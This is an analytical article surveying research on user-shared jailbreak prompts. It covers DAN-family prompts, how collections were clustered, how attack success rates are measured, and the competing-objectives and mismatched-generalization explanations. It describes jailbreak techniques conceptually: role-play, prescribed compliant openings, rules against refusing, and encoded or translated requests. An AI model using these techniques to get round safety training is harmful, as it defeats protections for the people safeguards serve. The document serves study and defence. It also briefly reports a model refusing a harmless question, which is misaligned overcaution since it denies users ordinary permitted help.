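# Classifying user-shared jailbreak prompts by the failure each exploits

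## What is a jailbreak prompt, and what does it mean to name the failure it exploits?

A jailbreak prompt is text that someone adds to a request to make an AI chatbot answer what it would otherwise refuse. People began to trade such prompts on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers use "in the wild" for prompts that ordinary users write and share, as opposed to those that laboratories or search algorithms produce. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 in-the-wild jailbreak prompts by the end of 2023.

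We can sort jailbreak prompts by what their words do or by what goes wrong inside the model when they work. Published classifications often blur this difference by using the language of causes to describe text. Knowing how a chatbot comes to refuse requests helps explain why the difference matters.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small chunk of text. Developers build the model in stages.

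Pretraining comes first and covers the widest range of material, including books, news articles, code and web forums. It trains the model to predict how each passage continues. Good prediction takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. A pretrained model can therefore continue a text in many voices, including unpleasant ones.

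Instruction tuning turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on sample requests paired with the kind of answer they want, ask people to compare alternative answers, then train it further to favour the ones people prefer. Safety training applies much the same methods to harmful requests, for which the preferred answer is to decline. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Anthropic developed, in which some workers picked the most helpful answers while others looked for the most harmful ones and ranked them. Instruction tuning and safety training overlap in practice, and Marks and colleagues group both as post-training.

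The finished model has been trained for several goals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) lists three: predicting text, following instructions and staying safe. For most requests, the same answer serves all three goals, but for some the goals conflict.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, usually with an apology or a short explanation. Companies may also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, but the model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. Even when a refusal is likely, it isn't guaranteed, so the same model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next.

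### The request and the text around it

Wei and colleagues write P for the forbidden request and P′ for the modified version that an attacker submits. One of their milder examples of P is a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. The jailbreak prompt is whatever turns P into P′, and it is often reusable, so the same paragraph can surround a question about vandalism or one about fraud. Shen and colleagues relied on this when they tested their collection. They combined each of 55 jailbreak prompts with each of 390 forbidden questions and asked every combination five times, for 107,250 samples.

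The topic of the request (drugs, fraud, hate speech) affects how much harm an answer could do, but it does not explain why the refusal failed. Encoding and translation are slightly harder to separate from the request because they rewrite it instead of adding text around it, but they can also be applied to any request.

The best-known family of user-shared jailbreak prompts, meaning a group that shares wording or a technique, is called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Shen and colleagues found the original prompt and its close variants in the earliest and most widespread cluster of their collection. The prompt tells ChatGPT to become a character named DAN and repeatedly insists that this character need not follow the usual rules. Wei and colleagues also note its dense instructions on how to play the part and its demand that answers open with a fixed label containing the character's name. Shen and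 colleagues saw no new prompts in this cluster after October 2023, perhaps because companies had kept patching their models against it. DAN is still a convenient example because it is simple in outline yet does several things at once.

### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of test requests that a model answers in substance when the jailbreak prompt is used. If a model answers 20 of 50 requests, the rate is 0.40, or 40%. Besides the prompt, the rate depends on the model, the choice of requests, the judge who decides what counts as an answer, and the number of tries, all of which vary between studies.

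If a model answers a request without a jailbreak prompt, there was no refusal to overcome and so no failure to name. How often this happens depends on the requests. Wei and colleagues took 32 requests from the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used on their own models, and GPT-4 answered 3% of them without a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions for 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, including political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice. Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 44% of these and GPT-3.5 answered 41%. Their average of 68.5% for GPT-3.5 with jailbreak prompts is therefore a rise from 41%, not from near zero, and in some scenarios adding a jailbreak prompt lowered the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a related criticism of another test set, whose "harmful"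 questions include one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. To avoid this problem, MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, requires testers to begin with a standard set of requests that models refuse.

Studies differ even more in how they judge success. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand and counted any harmful, on-topic answer as a success, without scoring its quality. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it only explained a concept when the question had asked for specific steps. Many other studies use automatic judges. The crudest method is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases on a list.

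*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on the scoring method. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. One attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, for which models have seen little text. Keyword matching counted 144 successes out of 150, which ranked translation first among the eight attacks. A language model using a stricter rubric, based on how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4 out of 150, which ranked translation last. Of the 50 responses the researchers examined from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

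A stricter judge is not necessarily right, and judges do not keep a stable order of strictness. In the same study, a third judge, a trained classifier, gave an attack built on nested fiction a success rate of zero, while the strict rubric gave it 37%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the responses against independent human labels, so their figures show that the judges disagree but not which one is wrong. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common automatic judges with human labels. On a set of 400 responses, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time. On a harder set, from which outright refusals had been removed, one widely used judge had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that human labellers considered about a third of the successes it reported to be failures. Each set came from a team that had also built one of the six judges, but the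 best judge led on both its own team's set and the other team's.

Errors of this kind do not cancel out. Let α be the true success rate. A judge that catches a share TPR of real successes, and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to compare two models, each with a true success rate of 0.5. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can report 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other if its errors are mostly false successes for the first and missed successes for the second. The same holds for two families of jailbreak prompts. If a judge misclassifies answers in a character's voice more often than encoded answers, role-play and encoding will seem to differ in strength when only the judge's accuracy differs.

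The number of attempts matters too, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts with the same prompt. Repetition can therefore defeat a refusal without a jailbreak prompt. When they put each of their 50 requests to the model Llama 2 a hundred times in its original wording, half of the requests succeeded at least once under the strict rubric. Chouldechova and colleagues obtained 83% on the same model with a different set of requests, 50 attempts each and a high randomness setting. That is close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 elaborate jailbreak methods, although the two figures come from different judges.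 Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

Rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly. A comparison within one study is more reliable, provided the requests, the judge and the number of tries stay fixed and the judge is about equally accurate on both sides of the comparison.

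### Three explanations of why the prompts work

- Competing objectives: the prompt makes refusal costly to the model's other training goals, such as following instructions.
- Mismatched generalization: the prompt lies where the model's abilities extend but its safety training does not.
- Persona selection: the prompt makes the model simulate a character other than its trained assistant.

Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization in 2023. Persona selection is based on a more general account of chatbots. Marks and colleagues named and described this account in 2026, crediting the idea to earlier writers. According to this account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

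A DAN prompt fits all three explanations, so reading it more closely won't decide among them. It gives the model a character to play, which fits persona selection. It piles up instructions and dictates how the answer must begin, which fits competing objectives. When the prompt first appeared, such a long script may well have been unlike anything in the safety training, which fits mismatched generalization.

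### Technique labels and mechanism labels

A technique label describes what the prompt's text does, such as assigning a role or encoding the request, so a reader can apply it from the text alone. A mechanism label describes what fails in the model when the prompt works. This is a causal claim, and it implies that the prompt would have failed, or worked less well, if that one thing about the model had been different.

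Labeling a jailbreak prompt "role-play" is like recording a patient's cough, while labeling it "persona selection" is like diagnosing the cause. Anyone can hear a cough, but a doctor who attributes it to asthma, rather than to a cold or smoke, makes a claim that a breathing test could prove wrong. One cause can also produce several symptoms, and a patient may have two causes at once.

A prompt can have the same technique label on every model but not the same mechanism label. *Jailbroken* reports tests of a popular role-play prompt from a sharing site on three models, with only the names of the model and its maker changed. The prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5, 75% with GPT-4, and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. A mechanism label that was true of GPT-4 could not be true of Claude, because Claude did not fail. A mechanism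 label therefore applies to a prompt together with a particular model, and strictly with a particular version of that model. A technique can also be present in a prompt without contributing to its success. DAN might succeed because of its character, or because of its rules, with the character having no effect.

Published taxonomies do not always keep to this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) classifies attacks by the "inference-time mechanism" they use to get past a model's safety controls, and MLCommons (2026) describes a rule that places every attack in exactly one category. The rule helps different people classify the same attack the same way, which a benchmark needs, but it cannot establish what failed in the model or that only one thing did. The seven "mechanism-oriented" families in *Guarding the Guardrails* include impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, which a reader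 can mostly recognise from the wording alone. Another family, goal conflict, comes closer to describing what happens in the model. The labels are still useful for detection, where it hardly matters why a prompt works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when its instructions included the taxonomy.

Peláez-González and colleagues object to classifying attacks by how the prompt is built. They sort attacks by the deficiency in the model that each exploits, adding weak robustness to the two failures that Wei and colleagues had named. But they write that the reasons safeguards fail under certain attacks "remain insufficiently understood", so their own assignments are hypotheses. Wei and colleagues were in a similar position. They could change a prompt and observe the response, but they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they described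 their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

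## What do collections of user-shared jailbreak prompts contain, and how do they cluster?

Researchers collect user-shared jailbreak prompts from the forums and websites where people post them, or from logs of conversations where people used them. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from one website by hand. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, did the same with 448 prompts from a wider range of sites. Shen and colleagues used software to group their 1,405 prompts by shared wording. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), GPT-4 picked out the techniques in 16,854 prompts from chat logs, and software grouped the techniques by meaning.

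| Collection | Prompts | Sources | Dates | Result of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78 | JailbreakChat | 11 February to 27 April 2023 | 10 patterns in 3 types |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 | 3 Reddit forums, 6 Discord servers, 3 websites, 2 datasets | December 2022 to December 2023 | 131 communities |
| Yu and colleagues | 448 | FlowGPT, JailbreakChat, GitHub, Reddit, Discord, blogs | published 2024 | 10 patterns in 5 categories |
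| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 16,854 | 2 chat logs | published 2024 | 5,688 clusters of techniques |

The collections overlap, so adding their totals overstates the number of distinct prompts. JailbreakChat, a site where users posted jailbreak prompts and voted on how well they worked, supplied all of Liu and colleagues' prompts and 79 of Shen and colleagues', from nearly the same months. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) draws on both collections, so it probably includes many prompts twice. Individual collections are also likely to contain repeats. Shen and colleagues' counts for their 14 sources add up to exactly their total of 1,405, which suggests that they counted a prompt again each time it appeared in a new source.

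Shen and colleagues relied mostly on the people who posted prompts to identify which ones were jailbreaks. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds and kept those with tags such as "jailbreak", along with everything from sites and forums devoted to the subject. This left 1,405, or about 9%. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and reached a kappa of 0.925, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This measures how well the three agreed with one another, not how often they agreed with the users' tags.

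The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Role-play is a common use of chatbots, so a prompt that includes it is not necessarily a jailbreak.

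### Sorting by hand

Three of Liu and colleagues' authors sorted the 78 prompts separately, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They compared results, merged some patterns, created others and sorted again until they agreed on ten. They then grouped the patterns into three types according to the intention behind the prompt:

- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but still asks the forbidden question.
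- Attention shifting changes the task as well, for instance from answering a question to continuing a text.
- Privilege escalation tries to lift the restrictions outright, for instance by having the model simulate a mode without them.

These labels mostly describe techniques, but their definitions also include claims about the model. Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT knows it is answering the question when a prompt uses pretending, and may not know it when a prompt shifts its attention. They could not have checked this because they had no access to the model's internals.

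One prompt can belong to several types. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 97.44% of prompts, privilege escalation in 17.96% and attention shifting in 6.41%. Out of 78 prompts, that comes to 76, 14 and 5, or 95 labels in all. Let n₂ be the number of prompts with two types and n₃ the number with all three. The surplus of labels over prompts is then

n₂ + 2n₃ = 95 − 78 = 17.

Only 5 prompts use attention shifting, so at most 5 can have all three types. If n₂ prompts have exactly two types and n₃ have all three, the number with more than one type is n₂ + n₃ = 17 − n₃, which is between 12 and 17.

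Liu and colleagues write that 77.6% of the prompts belong exclusively to pretending. No whole number out of 78 gives that percentage, but 59 out of 76 does, so the base must be the 76 prompts that use pretending. The other 17 have a second type. The two prompts without pretending, which the paper prints, have one type each, so 17 prompts, or 22% of the collection, are composite, meaning they use two or more techniques at once. None of them has all three types.

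The overlap is much larger at the level of patterns. Liu and colleagues tested each prompt 25 times per scenario, asking five questions five times each, so dividing the attempts they list for a pattern by 25 gives the number of prompts that use it.

| Type | Prompts | Patterns, with the number of prompts for each |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 76 | character role play 70, assumed responsibility 62, research experiment 2 |
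| Privilege escalation | 14 | superior model 10, sudo mode 2, simulated jailbreaking 2 |
| Attention shifting | 5 | text continuation 3, logical reasoning 2, program execution 2, translation 1 |

The pattern counts add up to 156, an average of exactly two per prompt. The three counts under privilege escalation add up to the 14 prompts of that type, which suggests the counts are consistent. Character role play (70 prompts) and assumed responsibility (62) both fall under pretending (76), so at least 70 + 62 − 76 = 56 prompts use both, and the two labels do little to tell prompts apart.

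Yu and colleagues avoided multiple labels by giving combined prompts a category of their own. Three researchers developed the categories, and two coders then applied them to all 448 prompts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. This statistic corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of prompts on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A high kappa means that other people could probably apply the scheme in the same way.

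Nearly half of the prompts, 218, asked the model to simulate another AI system or an altered version of itself. Another 141 used role-play, 42 dictated the form of the response, and 10 disguised the purpose of the request, for example as research. The other 37, or 8%, were hybrids.

Some form of role play is the most common approach in both hand-sorted collections. In Yu and colleagues' collection, 359 prompts (80%) fall under role-play or simulating another AI, and 70 (90%) in Liu and colleagues' collection use character role play. But the two teams drew the category boundaries differently. Liu and colleagues classify a prompt that has ChatGPT simulate a more powerful model as privilege escalation, while Yu and colleagues group it with prompts that invent a different AI altogether.

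The classifications also give different figures for how often prompts combine techniques. The share is 8% under Yu and colleagues' categories, 22% under Liu and colleagues' types, and at least 72% under Liu and colleagues' patterns. Broader categories miss more combinations because techniques that fall in the same category are counted as one. Any estimate of how common composite prompts are should therefore include the list of techniques used, whatever rule the coders followed when labelling prompts.

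### Grouping by wording

Shen and colleagues did not begin with categories. They let the groups emerge from the texts, in four steps:

1. They compared every prompt with every other, which makes 986,310 pairs, using the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Cart" becomes "chart" with one insertion, so the distance is 1. A common way to turn the distance d into a similarity between 0 and 1 is to divide by the length of the longer text: s = 1 − d / max(length of a, length of b).
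2. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. Only 0.457% of the pairs passed, or about 4,500 links.
3. They ran the Louvain algorithm to find communities, sets of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest.
4. They read the prompts in each of the larger communities and gave the community a name. To represent it, they picked the prompt closest to all the others.

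The Louvain algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that would fall there if the links were random:

Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (k_c / 2m)² ].

The sum runs over all communities. L_c is the total weight of the links inside community c, k_c is the total weight of the links attached to its members (with a link between two members counted twice), and m is the total weight of all links in the network. Each prompt starts as its own community. The algorithm moves prompts one at a time into a neighbour's community whenever this raises Q. When no move raises Q, it treats each community as a single point and repeats the process.

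The algorithm found 131 communities, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 in the same network, so the number depends little on the choice of algorithm. It depends more on the similarity threshold for linking prompts, which Shen and colleagues chose after examining the distribution of similarities. A higher threshold would have removed links and tended to split communities.

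Just over 90% of communities have fewer than nine prompts. On average, the prompts in each of these small communities appeared at two sources, from two accounts, over 42 days. The larger communities averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues named and studied 11 communities with nine or more prompts, although the percentage they report implies there were 12.

The names given to these communities describe different things. "Basic", which includes the original DAN prompt, and "Advanced" refer to how elaborate the prompts are. "Toxic" and "Narrative" refer to the kind of answer the prompts ask for, and "Exception" refers to the excuse that the usual ethical rules do not apply to the conversation.

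Edit distance measures copied wording, so a community is best understood as successive versions of a prompt that people copied, changed by a few sentences and reposted. The dates are consistent with this. The first prompt in the "Basic" community appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Across the larger communities, prompts arrived on websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord.

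The communities group prompts by similar wording, so they can separate prompts that rely on the same technique and group prompts that work for different reasons. In Shen and colleagues' lists of typical words, the character name "Dan" is among the ten most distinctive words of four of the 11 communities, and "betterdan" appears in a fifth. The "Advanced" community combines at least four techniques. Its prompts tell the model to discard earlier instructions, claim that a special mode is active, make false claims about what the model knows and forbid it to leave a question unanswered. A variant could drop the technique that made the original work and still stay in the community, because most of its wording would be the same.

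The method can also miss cases where one prompt was derived from another. Turning a short text into a long one takes at least as many insertions as the difference in length, so with the formula above, the similarity cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. "Basic" prompts average 426 tokens and "Advanced" prompts 934. If lengths in characters follow roughly the same ratio, a "Basic" and an "Advanced" prompt of average length can have a similarity of at most about 0.46. The program would not link them even if the longer prompt contained the whole of the shorter one.

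### Grouping by meaning

*WildTeaming at Scale* starts from two logs of chatbot conversations instead of posts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the first, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded. It contains more than a million conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024. The second, LMSYS-Chat-1M, is about the same size.

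WildTeaming took single-exchange conversations from the two logs in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the response. The researchers gave each prompt to Tulu 2, a small open model with light safety training, and kept the prompt if a classifier judged the model's response harmful. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 techniques, which they call tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and any new ones, and wrote a definition for each. Software converted the definitions into numbers representing their meaning and merged those that were close enough. This produced 105,438 uses of tactics in 5,688 clusters, with an average of 6.26 tactics per prompt.

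This method can recognise the same technique in two texts that share no wording, which edit distance cannot do. But it relies heavily on GPT-4's judgment. The same procedure found 1.8 to 2.1 tactics per prompt in three sets of ordinary safety-training data. Some of those prompts may be manipulative too, but the result suggests that the average of six tactics partly reflects how readily GPT-4 labels something a tactic.

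The number of clusters is also hard to interpret because it depends on sample size. *WildTeaming at Scale* presents the chat logs as the richest source of tactics, with 5,688 clusters against 510 in a set of DAN-type prompts, but it used 16,854 prompts from the logs and only 666 of the DAN type. A larger sample nearly always contains more rare tactics. The DAN set has more clusters per prompt, 0.77 against 0.34, but this ratio favors smaller samples because repeats become more common as a sample grows. A fair comparison would draw equally large samples from both. The average number of tactics per prompt does not have this problem, and it is similar for the two sources, at 6.26 for the logs and 6.57 for the DAN set.

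Chat logs also show how many people use a prompt and how often. Collections of posts don't show either, so neither can be inferred from the number of variants posted online, which Shen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues counted. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in their log were exact copies of texts circulating online. The seven most prominent account for 9,845 uses. Of these, DAN had the most users, 531, but they used it only 2,337 times. Narotica had the most uses, 3,903 by 211 people, or about 18 per person.

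### Later collections

Newer collections are larger but less limited to prompts that users wrote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, introduces JailbreakDB, which pools 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, including the output of published attack methods. The database records a source for every prompt, so a researcher can try to separate this output from user-written prompts, but the total is weak evidence of what users share.

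*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pools 2.2 million conversations, including some from hacking events and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chatbot conversations. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's text and the chatbot's as toxic. This rule would include an exchange of insults but miss a politely worded prompt that obtains instructions for fraud. The study found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations, but because of how it identified them, this finding may describe toxic conversations more than jailbreak prompts.

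Other researchers collect prompts by asking people to write them. *Guarding the Guardrails* uses conversations from an organised Italian-language challenge in which participants tried to break a model's safeguards. Such collections can include attempts that nobody would have posted, but the participants were responding to an assignment.

The 2023 prompts also remain in use. *JailMeter*, an evaluation framework from July 2026, lists Shen and colleagues' collection among its sources of manually written jailbreaks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* extends an earlier set of categories to cover newer prompts, such as those that give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

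### What the collections leave out

The most obvious gap in the collection is privately shared prompts. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results, which excluded smaller servers and those that do not advertise. On the servers they did find, some users asked others not to repost prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The "Anarchy" community took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites. If users kept a prompt secret more successfully, the collection would not include it.

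The sites where people share jailbreaks also change over time. JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, so all of Liu and colleagues' data on user-shared prompts comes from a few months of one site. From September 2023, websites, chiefly the general prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, supplied more than 75% of the new prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. Two of the 11 large communities appeared only on FlowGPT. Without that site, the collection would have missed these communities and jailbreak sharing would have seemed to decline.

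Prompts that failed are even harder to find. People tend to post what worked for them, or what they believe worked. Yu and colleagues then discarded prompts with negative votes, Liu and colleagues hand-picked the prompts they considered suitable, and *WildTeaming* kept only those that worked on Tulu 2. Without the failures, nobody can tell whether a common technique helps. If 80% of the surviving prompts use role-play, but 80% of the failed ones did too, role-play made no difference to success. Votes do not fill this gap, because they measure attention as well as quality. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses JailbreakChat's votes to simulate which prompts people would have picked over the course of 2023. Its simulated novices choose prompts in proportion to their net votes, and its experienced users choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. This is a reasonable model of popularity,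 but it does not show which prompts people actually used.

Public jailbreak prompts are less varied than the ideas people come up with, because people copy existing prompts. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get ChatGPT to write a fake news story. Of those who rated themselves as experienced, 41 imitated existing jailbreak prompts, often reusing the character names. The less experienced participants wrote more varied prompts, including a kind the researchers hadn't seen before, which presented the request as a way to protect people.

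*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who attack models for government institutes or for rewards from Anthropic. Of these, 19 use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. The closest pattern in Liu and colleagues' collection is translation, which has a single prompt. The researchers picked the 28 to cover a range of techniques, so the proportion doesn't estimate how common ciphers are among such testers. But the comparison does show that a technique can be nearly absent from a public collection and still be important to people who break current safeguards.

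### Success rates from 2023

The success rates in these studies differ widely, and they come from models that companies have since replaced. According to Liu and colleagues' table, 87% of attempts succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 75% on GPT-4. (Their text gives 87.2% as the GPT-4 rate, but that is the figure for GPT-3.5.) The rates fall to 83% and 66% without two of their eight scenarios, which covered topics that ChatGPT answered freely without a jailbreak prompt. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and found rates between 20% and 29% for their five categories, even though they counted any response other than a refusal as a success.

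Rankings of techniques are also unreliable. Simulated jailbreaking had the highest success rate in Liu and colleagues' results, at 93.5%, but only two prompts used it. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if software flagged the response as toxic, and found success rates of 16% for DAN and 71% for a prompt called JailMommy. Their moderation tool mostly flagged sexual content, so a prompt that people used for erotic writing was more likely to score well than one they used to ask about crime.

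Shen and colleagues' average of 68.5% for GPT-3.5 came from the March 2023 version. On the November version, the same prompts averaged 10.3%, while the rate without any jailbreak prompt barely changed. The November model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. When they used software to paraphrase the prompts, the average rose to between 34% and 38%, so the safeguard probably depended at least in part on familiar wording, the same feature that had defined the communities.

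## What do competing objectives and mismatched generalization each explain?

Both explanations attribute jailbreaks to how the model was trained. Competing objectives means that the goals of training conflict, while mismatched generalization means that the training to refuse does not cover every case. Wei and colleagues derived both explanations from public information about training methods, then used them to design jailbreak prompts, which they tested.

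### How each failure is supposed to happen

Under competing objectives, a prompt forces a choice between answering a forbidden request and giving a response that the model's other training heavily penalises. Wei and colleagues' main example tells the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase. They explain its success in three steps:

1. The instruction about the opening looks harmless. Training penalises refusals of harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening.
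2. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows an opening like that, so the model now gives refusal a low probability.
3. The model continues with the likelier text, which is an answer.

Another of their prompts tells the model not to use the usual language of refusals, such as apologies. Following this rule makes the words that normally begin a refusal less likely, so the model starts an answer instead. Pretraining then makes it more likely to continue the answer than to switch abruptly to a refusal.

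Mismatched generalization requires no such conflict. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with requests written in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols:

1. Pretraining text contains enough Base64 for a large model to learn to read it.
2. The model's training to follow instructions carries over to encoded instructions.
3. Safety training probably contains no encoded requests, and the training to refuse carries over less well.
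4. The model therefore treats the encoded request like any other instruction.

The request must still be readable. We can write the chance of a harmful answer as

P(answer) = P(understands) × P(does not refuse, given that it understands).

Encoding lowers the first factor and may raise the second, so it helps an attacker only if the gain outweighs the loss. Wei and colleagues also apply this explanation to translation, unusual output formats, and prompts that combine several unrelated requests.

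Later papers have not always kept these meanings. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the two types much as Wei and colleagues did. But *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) defines competing-objectives attacks as a search for whatever text makes a chosen harmful output most likely. This definition describes the attacker's procedure, and the search could find prompts that work for any reason. Peláez-González and colleagues define mismatched generalization by content, as the case where pretraining included unsafe material that the safety data left out. This leaves it unclear whether an encoded version of a familiar request would count.

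### What the 2023 experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including the unmodified request as a control and several variants of other methods. They tried each method with the 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model gave one answer per request, with randomness turned off. The researchers' hand labels included refusals, harmful answers and "unclear", which covered cases where the model had misunderstood the request.

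They also ran the three strongest methods on 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. GPT-4 had written these requests, and neither GPT-4 nor Claude answered them without a jailbreak prompt. Success rates stayed broadly similar. All three methods combine techniques, so the single-technique results on the 32 requests are more useful here. The table gives the share of those 32 requests that each model answered, with one request equal to about 0.03.

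| Change to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Compliant opening prescribed | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Neutral opening prescribed | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Rules against refusing | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Same rules, inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Request and answer encoded | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Only the request encoded | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
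| Only the answer encoded | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated requests mixed in | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The neutral opening and the inverted rules are ablations, which alter one part of a prompt to see how the result changes. On GPT-4, the compliant opening succeeded on seven requests and the neutral one on two. This difference is small enough that it could be chance. Even if all five extra successes came from requests that changed in the same direction, five coin tosses land the same way one time in 16. The difference on GPT-3.5 is clearer, at nine requests against one. On GPT-4, the rules against refusing succeeded on eight requests and the inverted rules on none. The inverted rules invite apologies, so they may push towards refusal as well as remove the pressure to answer. But the unmodified requests succeeded only once, so the gap is nearly as large when the rules against refusing are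 compared with no rules at all.

The ablations therefore support the claim that the particular opening and rules matter, and that adding instructions is not enough to produce the effect. They do not establish why the wording matters. Safety training may have included few requests with a prescribed opening, and mismatched generalization would then predict the same result.

Encoded requests succeeded more often on GPT-4 (0.34) than on GPT-3.5 (0.03), mostly because GPT-4 could read them. Wei and colleagues labelled 91% of GPT-3.5's responses unclear, and the model also failed a harmless control question in the same code. This fits the requirement that a model's abilities extend further than its refusals. GPT-4 produced no unclear responses, but it refused 66% of the encoded requests, compared with 94% of the plain ones. Its training to refuse evidently carried over to most encoded requests,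 so the mismatch was partial.

Encoding only the request raised GPT-4's rate to 0.09, while encoding the answer as well raised it to 0.34. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that what the model has already written affects whether it refuses, as with a prescribed opening. If they are right, their leading example of mismatched generalization depends partly on the same effect they use to explain competing objectives.

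### Role-play, Claude v1.3 and DAN

Wei and colleagues took four role-play prompts from JailbreakChat, the two with the most votes and the two with the highest scores on the site's scale. On GPT-4 these succeeded on 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of requests, and the one that never succeeded had the site's highest score.

The paper's text gives a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its table gives 0% for only three of the four and 9% (three of 32 requests) for the other. That fourth prompt adds to one of the others an instruction to include a particular sentence partway through the answer. The version without that sentence scored 0% on Claude, so the addition may account for the three successes, although it did not raise the rate on GPT-4 (50% with it, 53% without). Role-play still largely failed on Claude, while mixing in unrelated requests succeeded on 47% of requests and encoding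 on 38%.

The researchers conclude that training against one technique, as Anthropic had apparently done with role-play, leaves a model vulnerable to others. Under two of the four role-play prompts, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature. This suggests that the training had taught Claude to refuse partly because of the prompt's form, even when the request was harmless.

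Mismatched generalization fits the pattern well, since refusal held where training had apparently covered the technique and failed elsewhere. Competing objectives can also explain it, if extra training made refusal outweigh the instructions in role-play prompts. But that explanation can't be used to predict which objective will prevail. For example, the researchers assign both the prescribed opening and the rules against refusing to competing objectives, yet Claude resisted the first on every request and answered five requests under the second.

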